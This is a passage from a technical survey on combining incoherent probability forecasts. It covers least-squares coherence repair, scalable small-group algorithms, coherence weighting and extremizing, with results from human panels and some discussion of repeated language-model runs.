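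Asking about related events can make an estimate more precise as well as coherent. In another of their examples, someone puts the chance of an energy crisis in the next decade at 0.7. The same person puts it at 0.5 if solar power makes a breakthrough and 0.8 if it does not, and puts the chance of a breakthrough at 0.5. The last three numbers imply a 0.65 chance of a crisis, and combining this with the direct answer by least squares gives 0.67. If the errors are independent, the result has three times the precision of the direct answer, where precision is one divided by the variance.

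Errors in one person's answers are unlikely to be independent, because the person considers the same factors each time. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, the reconciled probability is still 0.67, but its precision is only 1.5 times that of the direct answer. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.9 would increase precision by only about 7%. The reconciled probability is the same whether the errors are independent or correlated at 0.5 or 0.9, so it does not show how much the extra questions improved precision.

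Lindley and colleagues thought that nobody could measure a belief repeatedly, because people remember their earlier answers. Separate runs of a language model have no memory of earlier runs, so repetition is easy, but averaging their answers does not remove the error they share.

### One repair for the whole panel

In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001) tested projection on college students' probability estimates for weather events. No student's estimates were coherent. The nearest coherent estimates were close to the original ones and reliably more accurate on the Brier score.

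That study repaired one person's estimates at a time. Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, extended the method to panels whose members judge overlapping but different events. Their coherent approximation principle is to choose the probabilities *p* that minimise

Σᵢ Σ_E (*p*(E) − *q*ᵢ(E))², subject to *p* being coherent

where *q*ᵢ(E) is evaluator *i*'s estimate for event E, and the inner sum covers only the events that evaluator *i* answered. A skipped question adds nothing to the sum, so the method needs no special rule for it. In the earlier example of two evaluators who each skipped a question, the 0.10 for the full year and the 0.20 for the first half both become 0.15.

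The minimisation pools and repairs at the same time. For an event with *N* answers, the sum of squared differences between *p* and the answers equals *N* times the squared difference between *p* and the average answer, plus the spread of the answers around their average. Because the spread does not depend on *p*, an organisation can average the answers to each question first and then project the averages, weighting each event by its number of answers. All three evaluators in the example panel answered every question, so the joint repair of their nine numbers is also 0.26, 0.26 and 0.74. When every evaluator is coherent and answers every question, the averages are already coherent and the principle gives the linear pool.

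On a panel, the guarantee applies to the average evaluator. Replacing each row of the example panel with the panel's averages reduces the average evaluator's total squared error by 0.0264, which is the spread of the answers. Projection then reduces it by at least another 0.0056. The joint repair can still be worse than an individual evaluator's own answers. If there is no incident, evaluator 1's row scores 0.0696, better than the joint repair's 0.2028. If the panel had been three copies of evaluator 2, averaging would not have reduced the error, but projection would still have reduced it by at least 0.0056. Projection can therefore reduce an error that identical runs share, provided the error makes the answers incoherent.

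Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, objects to how the principle treats missing answers. Suppose exactly one of X, Y and Z will happen. One evaluator assigns them probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Another assigns 0.2 to X and 0.6 to Y but skips Z, although these answers imply 0.2 for Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result with Z left blank | 0.113 | 0.462 | 0.425 |
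| Result with 0.2 written in for Z | 0.150 | 0.500 | 0.350 |

Filling in the implied answer changes the result even though it adds no information, because if it is left blank, the first evaluator's 0.5 is the only answer for Z. Pettigrew proves that no smooth measure of distance avoids this problem. The remedy is to fill in every implied answer before pooling. If an evaluator's answers allow more than one value for a blank, Pettigrew proposes choosing the least opinionated one, at least when the aim is to describe the opinion of a group such as the co-authors of a scientific paper.

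The objection is strong for coherent evaluators, the only kind Pettigrew considers. An incoherent evaluator's answers may imply several values for a missing answer, or none. An organisation that controls the questions can avoid much of the difficulty by asking every question in every run.

### Repair in small groups

Exact repair becomes very hard as the list of events grows. With *n* basic events that can each happen or not, there are up to 2ⁿ possible outcomes, and a coherent set of estimates is a weighted average of them. Ten basic events can give 1,024 outcomes, and 30 can give more than a billion. Hess and Levine note that the corners of the coherent region are easy to describe, but its flat sides, which correspond to the rules that estimates must obey, are harder to describe.

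Finding an exact repair is NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Suppose each statement in a list of complicated logical statements is given a probability of 1. These estimates are coherent only if all the statements can be true together. An exact repair would leave the numbers unchanged if and only if they can, so finding one would also settle whether the statements can all be true, which is a standard NP-hard problem. Osherson and Vardi used simulated annealing, a random search that makes gradually smaller changes, and needed many hours for a panel of reasonable size.

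In 2006, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, found a much faster approximation. People usually judge fairly simple events, such as "the stock rises and the economy grows", so most of the relevant rules link only two or three estimates. The algorithm repairs these small groups in turn:

1. Average the answers to each question.
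2. Divide the events into small, overlapping groups. One kind of group holds an event and its negation. Another holds two events and the event that both happen, or that at least one does.
3. Replace the estimates in one group by the nearest coherent ones and leave all the others alone.
4. Do the same for the next group, starting from the updated numbers.
5. Go through all the groups again until the numbers stop changing.

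In the example panel, one group can contain A and not-A, and another A and B. Repairing the first group gives 0.25 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.75 for not-A. Repairing the second replaces A and B with their average, 0.265. A and not-A now sum to 1.015, so repairing the first group again lowers each by 0.0075. Averaging A and B again then gives 0.261 for both, with not-A at 0.7425. Further repairs converge on 0.26 for A and B and 0.74 for not-A.

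No step can increase the total Brier score, whatever the outcome. Each local repair projects the probabilities onto the set of assignments that obey one group's rules. Every possible outcome also obeys those rules, so de Finetti's geometric argument applies at every step. An organisation can therefore stop early and still have probabilities at least as accurate in total as the ones it began with.

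Predd and colleagues prove that the numbers converge and that every group ends up coherent. The result is the nearest such set to the original numbers when every rule is an equation, such as A and not-A summing to 1, but it may not be when some rules are inequalities, such as B being at most A.

A more serious limitation is that the whole list can be incoherent even when every group is coherent. Suppose at most one of three firms can win a contract. A panel gives each firm a probability of 0.5 and gives 0 to each pair of firms both winning. The probabilities for any two firms and their joint win are coherent, since 0.5 + 0.5 does not exceed 1. But the three firms' probabilities sum to 1.5, when they should sum to at most 1. The algorithm would change nothing unless one of its groups contained all three firms. Larger groups catch more contradictions but take longer to repair.

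The same failure occurs in systems built from several language models. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) examines agents whose components each see only part of a problem. The combined probabilities can be incoherent even when every component is coherent. The paper measures the failure by the distance from the combined probabilities to the nearest coherent set. A system can calculate this distance while it runs if someone has specified how the components' events are related.

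### Five panels of people

Predd and colleagues tested the algorithm on five existing sets of forecasts. Business students at Rice University had judged events involving stocks in the third quarter of 2000, and other Rice students had judged economic indicators in late 2001. Two panels of basketball enthusiasts had each forecast a Houston Rockets game. Houston homeowners had judged events involving the local property market and pollution.

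Each person gave probabilities for 34 randomly chosen events. Ten were basic, and 24 combined two basic events with "and" or "or", sometimes negating the second. The stock panel's events were built from 30 basic events, and the other panels' from ten. The researchers knew which events had happened, so they could compare four versions of the forecasts: each person's own, each person's after individual repair, the panel's linear average, and the panel's joint repair. The table gives the average Brier score per event, where lower is better.

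| Panel | People | Own forecasts | Individual repair | Linear average | Joint repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

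Joint repair had the best score on every panel. De Finetti's result guaranteed that it would beat the original forecasts however the games and markets turned out, so the size of the gain is more informative. Its gain over the linear average was 0.041 for stocks and between 0.005 and 0.015 on the other panels. The stock gain was probably larger because that panel's questions came from three times as many basic events. Fewer people answered the same question, so averaging could improve the forecasts less, which left more room for improvement from using the logical links between questions.

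A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. The stock panel's original forecasts scored clearly worse than that. Joint repair removed a large avoidable error, but the repaired forecasts scored only slightly better than 0.25, so they were still not very informative.

The researchers also calculated a measure that repair is not guaranteed to improve: the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that did not. Higher is better. Individual repair raised it on all five panels, including from 0.064 to 0.109 for stocks. Joint repair raised it further for stocks, to 0.114, but scored lower than individual repair on the other four panels and left economic indicators unchanged at 0.153. The advantage of joint repair over individual repair therefore depends partly on using the Brier score.

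Joint repair of the stock panel's 1,598 forecasts took about ten seconds on a computer of the time, while simulated annealing took hours. The forecasts of all five panels settled within ten passes through the groups. The approximation lost little accuracy where the researchers could check it. For individual repair of the stock forecasts, an exact solution scored 0.272, the small-group algorithm 0.273 and simulated annealing 0.276.

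The journal version, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), emphasises that this lets panel members skip events they know little about, and that nobody has to make their probabilities coherent first. These panels were all human, and the first test of projection on a language model came in 2026.

### Other scoring rules

The guarantee extends beyond the Brier score. Lindley extended de Finetti's result to a broad class of scores in 1982, but his theorem was hard to interpret because it required transforming the forecasts before checking whether they were coherent. Predd and colleagues removed the transformation in their 2007 paper, published in a journal in 2009. They showed that, for every continuous proper scoring rule, any incoherent set of estimates can be replaced by a coherent set with a better total score in every outcome, and that no coherent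 set can be improved on in this way. Each event can have its own proper score, so an organisation can penalise errors on some events more heavily than on others.

The proof follows de Finetti's geometry with a different measure of distance. Every continuous proper score has a corresponding distance, called a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score, it is the squared Euclidean distance. Replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, as measured by a score's divergence, improves that score in every outcome. The other half of the theorem, that no rival set of probabilities beats a coherent set in every outcome, follows from the definition of a proper score. Such a rival would also have a better expected score under the coherent probabilities, which contradicts that definition.

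Predd and colleagues left open whether the result holds for scores that jump as a forecast changes. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) addressed a different question in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, extending the theory to infinite lists of forecasts.

Repairing by squared distance guarantees an improvement only in the Brier score. The example panel's logarithmic score happens to improve too, with its totals for the three outcomes falling from 4.086 to 4.041, from 3.142 to 2.995 and from 0.908 to 0.903. But suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and a panel gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.70 and 0.70. The nearest coherent set by squared distance is 0, 0.5 and 0.5. If the first event then happens, the total Brier score improves from 1.94 to 1.50, but the total logarithmic score rises from 6.32 to infinity. Repairing with the distance that corresponds to the logarithmic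 score would have kept the first estimate above 0.

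## Giving coherent judges more weight, 2008 to 2024

The joint repair in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* counts every answer to a question equally, even if some evaluators' probabilities are much closer to coherent than others'. A year later, *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty* (2009) proposed giving more weight to more coherent people. Weighting by past success requires a record of questions with known outcomes, but an organisation can measure coherence as soon as each evaluator has given two or more related answers.

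The usual measure is the distance *d* between an evaluator's raw answers and the nearest coherent set, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, turn it into a weight with the formula

*w* = e^(−β*d*)

where β sets how severely incoherence counts. With β = 0 all weights are equal. With their choice of β = 5, a perfectly coherent evaluator has a weight of 1, and one at a distance of 0.50 has a weight of 0.082. The pool is then the weighted average of the repaired answers. It needs no second repair, because any weighted average of coherent sets is coherent.

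For the example panel, with β = 5, the calculation is:

| | Repaired A | Repaired B | Repaired not-A | Distance | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 0.150 | 0.140 | 0.850 | 0.071 | 0.702 | 0.347 |
| Evaluator 2 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.740 | 0.075 | 0.688 | 0.340 |
| Evaluator 3 | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.627 | 0.091 | 0.635 | 0.313 |

The weighted averages are 0.257 for A, 0.254 for B and 0.743 for not-A. Equal weights would give 0.261, 0.258 and 0.739, so weighting changes each average by only 0.004 here.

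Other formulas change the estimate for A much more. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, compare the exponential formula with two alternatives. One ranks the evaluators from most to least coherent and weights each by 1 divided by its rank, which lowers the estimate to 0.221. The other weights each evaluator by how far its distance falls below the largest on the panel, as a fraction of that largest distance. The least coherent evaluator therefore always has a weight of 0, and the estimate is 0.199. Although the three distances are nearly the same, the organisation would buy its $250,000 safeguard under the exponential formula and reject it under either alternative.

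The distances also favour low estimates. All three evaluators make the same proportional mistake, putting B at 1.4 times A, but evaluator 1's violation is 0.04 because its probabilities are small, while evaluator 3's is 0.12. On a panel about rare risks, coherence weights could therefore lower the pooled risk estimate for a reason unrelated to skill. Measuring the distance in log odds would reduce this problem.

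### Election forecasts and trivia questions

The largest test used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people about the 2008 US presidential election. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, added weights to the small-group repair algorithm and tried two measures of credibility: the incoherence penalty, which is how far a person's answers are from being coherent, and consensus deviation, which is how far they are from the group's. The weighted versions were significantly more accurate than unweighted repair and took about as long to run.

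Weighting by consensus deviation favors judges who agree with the panel, whether or not their estimates are coherent. This is reasonable if people's errors are mostly independent, but if most of a panel shares an error, the method gives less weight to the judges who don't make it.

Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked extra questions to measure coherence. In their trivia experiments, 58 psychology students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The researchers used the answers to the related statements to repair and weight each student's estimates. Across two studies, the method improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

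The choice of related questions mattered because people often answer 0.5 when they have no idea. Someone who gives 0.5 to both "Armstrong was first" and "Armstrong was not first" is coherent. Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they left out such pairs and checked only that the probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin add up to the probability for "one of the two". Three answers of 0.5 break that rule, since 0.5 + 0.5 is not 0.5. Their distance from the nearest coherent set is 0.29, which with β = 5 gives a weight of 0.24.

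It is less clear that a person's coherence on some questions predicts their accuracy on others. Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, found that repair always improved accuracy, while the benefit of weighting varied with the weighting formula and how they asked for the probabilities. Weighting helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones. Collins and colleagues found the same when they reanalysed the trivia data. Weights based on a student's coherence on the other 59 topics helped only slightly, and hardly at all when related statements came one after another. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed a separate questionnaire that measures how well people understand and apply the rules of probability.

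### Fifty intelligence analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested repair, weighting and averaging on probability estimates from 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a fictitious region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of its population. They learned how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, and which of these a captured person had. They then estimated the probability that the person belonged to each tribe. Bayes' rule, with the characteristics treated as independent within each tribe, gives 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31 for the four tribes.

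Half of the analysts used the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that several intelligence services teach. The analyst draws a table of evidence and hypotheses, rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, ignoring any evidence in its favour.

The technique did not help. The four probabilities should have summed to 1, but their sum averaged 1.77 among analysts who used the technique and 1.54 among those who did not. The average absolute error (the gap between an estimate and the correct probability) was 0.26 with the technique and 0.21 without it. With 25 people in each group, neither difference was statistically significant. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, again found no improvement in coherence in an experiment with 227 people and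 less reliable evidence.

Repairing and averaging the numbers helped much more:

| Estimates | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers between 0 and 1 | 0.33 |
| Individual analysts, raw | 0.23 |
| Random numbers, repaired | 0.21 |
| Individual analysts, repaired | 0.15 |
| Equal-weight average of all 50 repaired analysts | 0.09 |

Repair removed 35% of the original error, and repair with averaging removed 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first three analysts. Coherence weighting was slightly worse than equal weights. Least-squares repair was not clearly the best method, because dividing each analyst's four numbers by their sum reduced the individual error to 0.13.

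These gains are weaker evidence of the analysts' skill than they seem. Ignoring all the evidence and giving each tribe 0.25 would have produced an error of 0.135, lower than the typical analyst's after least-squares repair. Averaging also reduced the error of random numbers by about as much as it reduced the analysts' error, because averages of repaired random numbers approach 0.25 for each tribe. But the analysts did have some real information to combine, since averaging more of them brought the ranking of the tribes closer to the correct one, which averaging random numbers did not do.

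### Two reasons why coherence might predict accuracy

Collins and colleagues propose two explanations for why weighting sometimes works. In some tasks, people need the rules of probability to find the right answer, so the same skill makes their answers both coherent and accurate. In others, coherence is a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will give a probability of 1 for Armstrong, 0 for Aldrin and 1 for "one of the two". These answers are coherent even if the person has never thought about the rules.

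The trivia experiments support the second explanation. One group of students judged related statements consecutively, while the other judged a statement on each of the other topics before returning to the same topic. Weighting worked better for the second group. People can make their guesses add up when they judge related statements together, but after dozens of other questions they have probably forgotten their earlier numbers, so those who are still coherent are more likely to know the answer. An organisation that uses coherence to identify knowledgeable judges should therefore separate related questions, even though this makes the raw answers less coherent.

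For the first explanation, Collins and colleagues reanalysed four experiments in which 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics on their genes. For anyone who used these statistics correctly, the only coherent answer was also the right one.

In both datasets they repaired every person's answers before weighting them, so the gains come from weighting alone. Compared with equal weights, the best combination of formula, severity and group size reduced the average absolute error by 21.4% on trivia and 38.0% on turtles. These are the best of many combinations, so an organisation that has to choose a formula in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

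The turtle result seems to conflict with the analyst study, where people also had all the statistics they needed but weighting did not help. Mandel and colleagues suggest that repair had already provided most of the benefit in their task. Another likely reason is that the two studies used different rules to check coherence. The analysts' weights depended only on whether four numbers summed to 1, which an analyst can achieve without using the evidence. The rules in the turtle experiments connected each answer to the supplied statistics.

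Strong weighting sometimes reduced accuracy. With β = 100, a person at a distance of 0.05 has less than 1% of the weight of a perfectly coherent person, so a few people determine the result. In one version of the turtle task, groups of 100 did slightly worse than groups of 25 under this weighting. Collins and colleagues traced this to four participants who had answered 0.50 to everything. A larger group was more likely to include one of them, and no formula based on coherence alone can distinguish them from experts, because their answers were coherent despite an average error of about 0.25.

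Strong weights also favour people who are certain, since answers of 0 and 1 are easy to keep coherent. That helps with trivia, where the correct probability is always 0 or 1, but it badly reduces accuracy when a confident person is wrong. Collins and colleagues generally prefer the exponential formula because its β allows moderate weights. They also advise against checks that are trivially easy to pass.

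### Weights for runs and models

Weighting helps in the human studies because people differ in knowledge and care. Runs of one model have the same knowledge, and a simple calculation suggests that weighting them by coherence would achieve little. Suppose a model's typical answers are 0.20 for A and 0.80 for not-A, and one run answers 0.20 + *e*₁ and 0.80 + *e*₂. These sum to 1 + *e*₁ + *e*₂, so the run's incoherence depends on the sum of the two errors. Repair changes its estimate for A to 0.20 + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/2, so the remaining error depends on their difference. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, their sum gives no information about their difference, so the more coherent run is no more accurate after repair.

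Under these assumptions, unequal weights only reduce the benefit of averaging. If three such runs had the example panel's distances, weighting them with β = 100 would make their average only as precise as an equally weighted average of 2.2 runs. With β = 5, both the loss and any gain would be negligible.

The argument fails if some evaluators make larger errors than others. A large violation then suggests that the evaluator's remaining error is also large, so weighting by coherence could help on a panel of different models or of models and people. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found that the more coherent of 15 models also tended to forecast stock returns more accurately, but it did not test coherence weights. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so even replacing the least accurate model with the most accurate would have improved the score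 by 0.019.

Within one model, coherence may be more useful for comparing answers to different questions than for comparing runs. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event directly, and also for the separate probabilities from which it could be calculated. In every model, answers tended to be less accurate when the direct and calculated probabilities were further apart. Part of this is automatic, because two very different probabilities cannot both be close to the truth. An organisation could still use a large gap as a warning that a question needs more evidence or a human expert. A small gap would be weaker evidence that an answer is accurate, since a model can be coherent and wrong.

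Coherence weights also don't account for how much the evaluators' errors overlap. If a panel consists of ten perfectly coherent runs of one model and one person whose estimates are a distance of 0.10 from coherence, then with β = 5 the person's share of the weight falls from 9.1% under equal weighting to 5.7%. The runs share most of their errors, so the person is the panel's only independent source, yet the formula reduces that person's weight.

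## Pushing the average toward 0 or 1, 2014 to 2022

For a yes-or-no event, the linear and logarithmic pools always lie between the panel's lowest and highest estimates. But when evaluators have different evidence, their combined evidence can justify a more confident forecast than any of them gave. Extremizing is meant to correct for this by multiplying the pooled log odds by a factor above 1, which moves the forecast toward 0 or 1.

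If two evaluators start from a probability of 0.5 and each raises it to 0.70 after seeing some evidence, each one's evidence has multiplied the odds by 0.70/0.30 = 7/3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the odds multiply, as they did for the two experts at 9 to 1, giving 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, a probability of 49/58 = 0.845. If both evaluators read the same report, the odds change only once and the probability stays at 0.70. Both pools give 0.70 in either case.

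When the evidence is independent, the average is too close to 0.5 even though each evaluator is calibrated. Suppose two evaluators each have evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, so each always answers 0.70 or 0.30. Both answer 0.70 on 29% of questions, and the event happens in 84.5% of those cases. Both answer 0.30 on another 29%, and the event happens in 15.5% of those. They disagree on the remaining 42%, where the average of 0.50 is right. The average has an expected Brier score of 0.193, and doubling its log odds improves this to 0.181. If the two evaluators always share their evidence, however, the average scores 0.210 and doubling worsens it to 0.231. In this example, extremizing by mistake does more harm than failing to extremize.

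Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that the linear pool is underconfident in general when calibrated forecasters disagree. Satopää and Ungar (2015) argued similarly that a weighted average of forecasts of quantities stays too close to the long-run mean because it does not add up what the forecasters know. According to *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, this fault affects every method whose result always falls strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts. If forecasters use different information accurately, no such method can use all of it.

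### Two sources of caution

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), by Jonathan Baron and colleagues, separates two causes. One is random error near the ends of the probability scale. Suppose the right forecast is 0.95, and two people misjudge its log odds by 1.5 in opposite directions. They answer 0.99 and 0.81, which average 0.90, because there is little room above 0.95 and the downward error moves the probability much further. The mean of the log odds is still right, and Baron and colleagues say the median also avoids this effect. An organisation that uses the logarithmic pool has therefore already corrected for most of it.

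The second cause affects the mean, the median and the logarithmic pool. Sensible forecasters know that they have seen only part of the evidence, so they stay closer to 0.5 than they would with all of it. Averaging preserves this caution even when other panel members have the missing evidence. The first cause doesn't affect the median, so comparing the corrections that the median and the mean need can in principle separate the effects of the two causes.

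The second cause gives little reason to extremize runs of one model, since they have hardly any separate evidence to combine.

### The formula and its first large test

If *p* is the pooled probability and *a* is the extremizing factor, the extremized probability *q* satisfies

ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *a* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

which is the same as *q* = *p*ᵃ/(*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ). With *a* = 2, a pooled forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* traces the probability form to Karmarkar in 1978 and notes that it leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged for any factor.

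Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derived the same correction from a model of how experts make forecasts. In the model, each expert's log odds equal the right log odds divided by a common factor *a*, plus random error. Averaging the experts' log odds reduces the random error, and multiplying the average by *a* undoes the division. Only *a* has to be estimated, which limits the risk of fitting noise in the data.

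The data were forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. The extremized logarithmic pool had the best Brier score of the methods compared. The ordinary logarithmic pool did better than the linear pool and the median, but worse than some more elaborate methods.

Estimates of the best factor ranged from 1.16 to 3.92. For event A in the example panel, where the logarithmic pool is 0.186, these two factors give 0.15 and 0.003, so the organisation's expected loss is either $153,000 or $3,000. The data therefore supported extremizing much more clearly than any particular factor. A factor chosen after the outcomes are known also tends to perform better on those questions than on new ones.

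### Starting from a base rate

The formula moves every forecast below 0.5 toward 0, which makes sense only if the forecasters started from 0.5. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain there has seen evidence for rain. If two people forecast 30% from different evidence, the combined probability should be above 30%, but the ordinary formula puts it below 30%.

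The remedy is to extremize away from the base rate, the probability that everyone would give before seeing any particular evidence. If *m* is the mean log odds of the forecasts and *b* the log odds of the base rate, the extremized log odds are

*b* + *a*(*m* − *b*)

In Phoenix, *b* is −2.197 and *m* is −0.847. With a factor of 2, the extremized log odds are 0.503 and the chance of rain is 0.62. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, because the odds start at 1/9 and each piece multiplies them by 27/7. The ordinary formula with the same factor gives 0.16.

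Lichtendahl and colleagues explain the correction as the removal of a double count. Each forecast combines the base rate with private evidence, so an average of two forecasts includes the base rate twice and ends up too close to it. If the forecasters also share evidence that the person combining their forecasts has not seen, the right correction is smaller. In some of their models it even reverses, so that the combined forecast should be closer to the base rate than the average is. They warn that statistical models trained on the same data often pick up the same features. (Later studies measured how strongly language models' errors overlap.)

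*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, by Powell, Satopää and colleagues, also describes moving the average away from a prior probability as the more precise version of extremizing. This version is harder to apply because someone has to choose the prior, and there may be few comparable cases on which to base it for a reportable incident in a new kind of AI system.

### How much the evidence overlaps

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) calculates the best factor from the overlap between forecasters' information. In its model, the event happens if the sum of many small pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against, is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and reports the probability that the full sum is positive. That probability is 0.5 for a forecaster who sees none of the evidence and 0 or 1 for one who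 sees all of it.

Let δ be the share of all the evidence that each forecaster uses, and λ the fraction of that share which any two forecasters have in common. For *N* forecasters, the best factor is

γ√(1 − δ)/√(1 − δγ), where γ = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)λ)

The factor multiplies the average of the forecasts' probits. The probit of a probability *p* is the point on a standard normal distribution that has probability *p* below it. Probits behave much like log odds and make the algebra easier. The quantity γ is the effective number of evaluators when λ is the correlation between the sums they see.

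If each evaluator in the example panel uses 20% of the evidence, the results for event A are:

| Overlap (λ) | Effective number (γ) | Factor | Estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.24 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 0.17 |

The average probit alone gives 0.19, and complete overlap would leave that unchanged. At an overlap of 0.9, increasing the panel from three evaluators to thirty raises the factor only from 1.08 to 1.12. The same three numbers could therefore imply anything from a negligible risk to nearly one in five, depending on the overlap, which can't be inferred from those numbers. The model also assumes that every forecaster starts at 0.5, so the lowest estimates would be wrong if incidents have a low base rate.

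A small push away from 0.5 is more likely to improve the average probit than to worsen it, unless all the forecasters have the same information. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar suggest that this partly explains why extremizing does well over large sets of questions, even though it makes some individual forecasts worse.

They also estimate δ and λ from the forecasts on a single event, without any past outcomes. Forecasts far from 0.5 suggest the forecasters have a lot of evidence, and forecasts close together suggest their evidence is the same. They tried this on 44 "superforecasters", whom the Good Judgment Project had selected for their accuracy in the previous year of a US government forecasting tournament. The group forecast 123 events, 23 of which happened, and each event received about 24 forecasts on average.

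| Method | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Overall frequency of the events, for every question | 0.152 |
| Linear pool | 0.132 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.128 |
| Average probit | 0.128 |
| Average probit, extremized for estimated overlap | 0.123 |

The gain of 0.005 over the logarithmic pool is encouraging but small for a test on 123 events. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar present the test as a demonstration.

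The method would be risky for repeated runs of one model. It treats every difference between forecasts as a difference in information, but runs given the same question differ because of sampling noise. If their answers happened to scatter widely, the method would extremize their average as if the runs had used different evidence.

The tournament results fit the idea that overlap matters. Extremizing generally improved the project's averages, but the averages of superforecaster teams often needed little or none. Team members knew a lot and shared it with one another, so each forecast already contained most of the team's information. Averages of forecasts from people who rated their own expertise highly also needed less extremizing. In the model, more knowledge requires a larger factor if the overlap stays the same, so the model can explain the low factors for knowledgeable people only if their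 information overlapped a lot.

### A factor for unknown overlap

An organisation often has no estimate of the overlap. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) looks for a factor that performs acceptably whatever the overlap is. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes this as letting an adversary choose what the experts know from a broad class of possibilities.

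Some restriction on the adversary is necessary. Suppose two experts each see one of two coin flips and forecast whether the flips differ. Each always answers 0.5, so no formula can recover the answer from their forecasts, even though together they know it. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases with a condition called projective substitutes, which roughly requires that each expert's evidence adds less when more of the other evidence is already known. More precisely, if one expert's evidence becomes known to everyone, any group of experts must be at least as good as before at predicting what any other group believes. The earlier example of the jack, queen and king violates the condition because the two players' cards are much more informative together than separately.

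Their result concerns estimates of a quantity, such as economic growth, when the person combining them knows its prior mean. It measures a method by how much it reduces the expected squared error of simply reporting that mean, as a fraction of the reduction possible with all the experts' evidence. For *k* experts, they prove a guarantee for averaging the estimates and moving the average away from the prior mean by a factor of

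*k*(√(3*k*² − 3*k* + 1) − 2)/(*k*² − *k* − 1)

The factor is 1.29 for two experts and 1.42 for three, and it approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. With three experts, the method always achieves at least 0.596 of the possible reduction. Averaging alone guarantees 0.520, and no method that ignores the prior mean can guarantee more than 0.556.

The factor is a compromise between panels with different amounts of shared evidence. In one of their examples, three experts with independent evidence need a factor of 3, while three with identical evidence need a factor of 1, so any fixed factor in between is too small for the first panel and too large for the second. An organisation that knows its panel consists of copies of one model can do better by using a factor close to 1, because it knows that the copies' evidence overlaps almost completely.

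Knowing that the evidence is separate does not determine the factor either. Suppose two people each see a different flip of the same coin, and both flips are heads. If the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and the question is whether it is two-headed, each person answers 2/3. The probability given both flips is 4/5, so the right factor on the log odds is 2. If the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the question is whether the next flip will be heads, each person again answers 2/3. The probability given both flips is now 3/4, so the right factor is 1.58. In this second case the two flips are not independent given the outcome of the next one, because all three depend on the coin's unknown chance of heads.

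### The test on Metaculus

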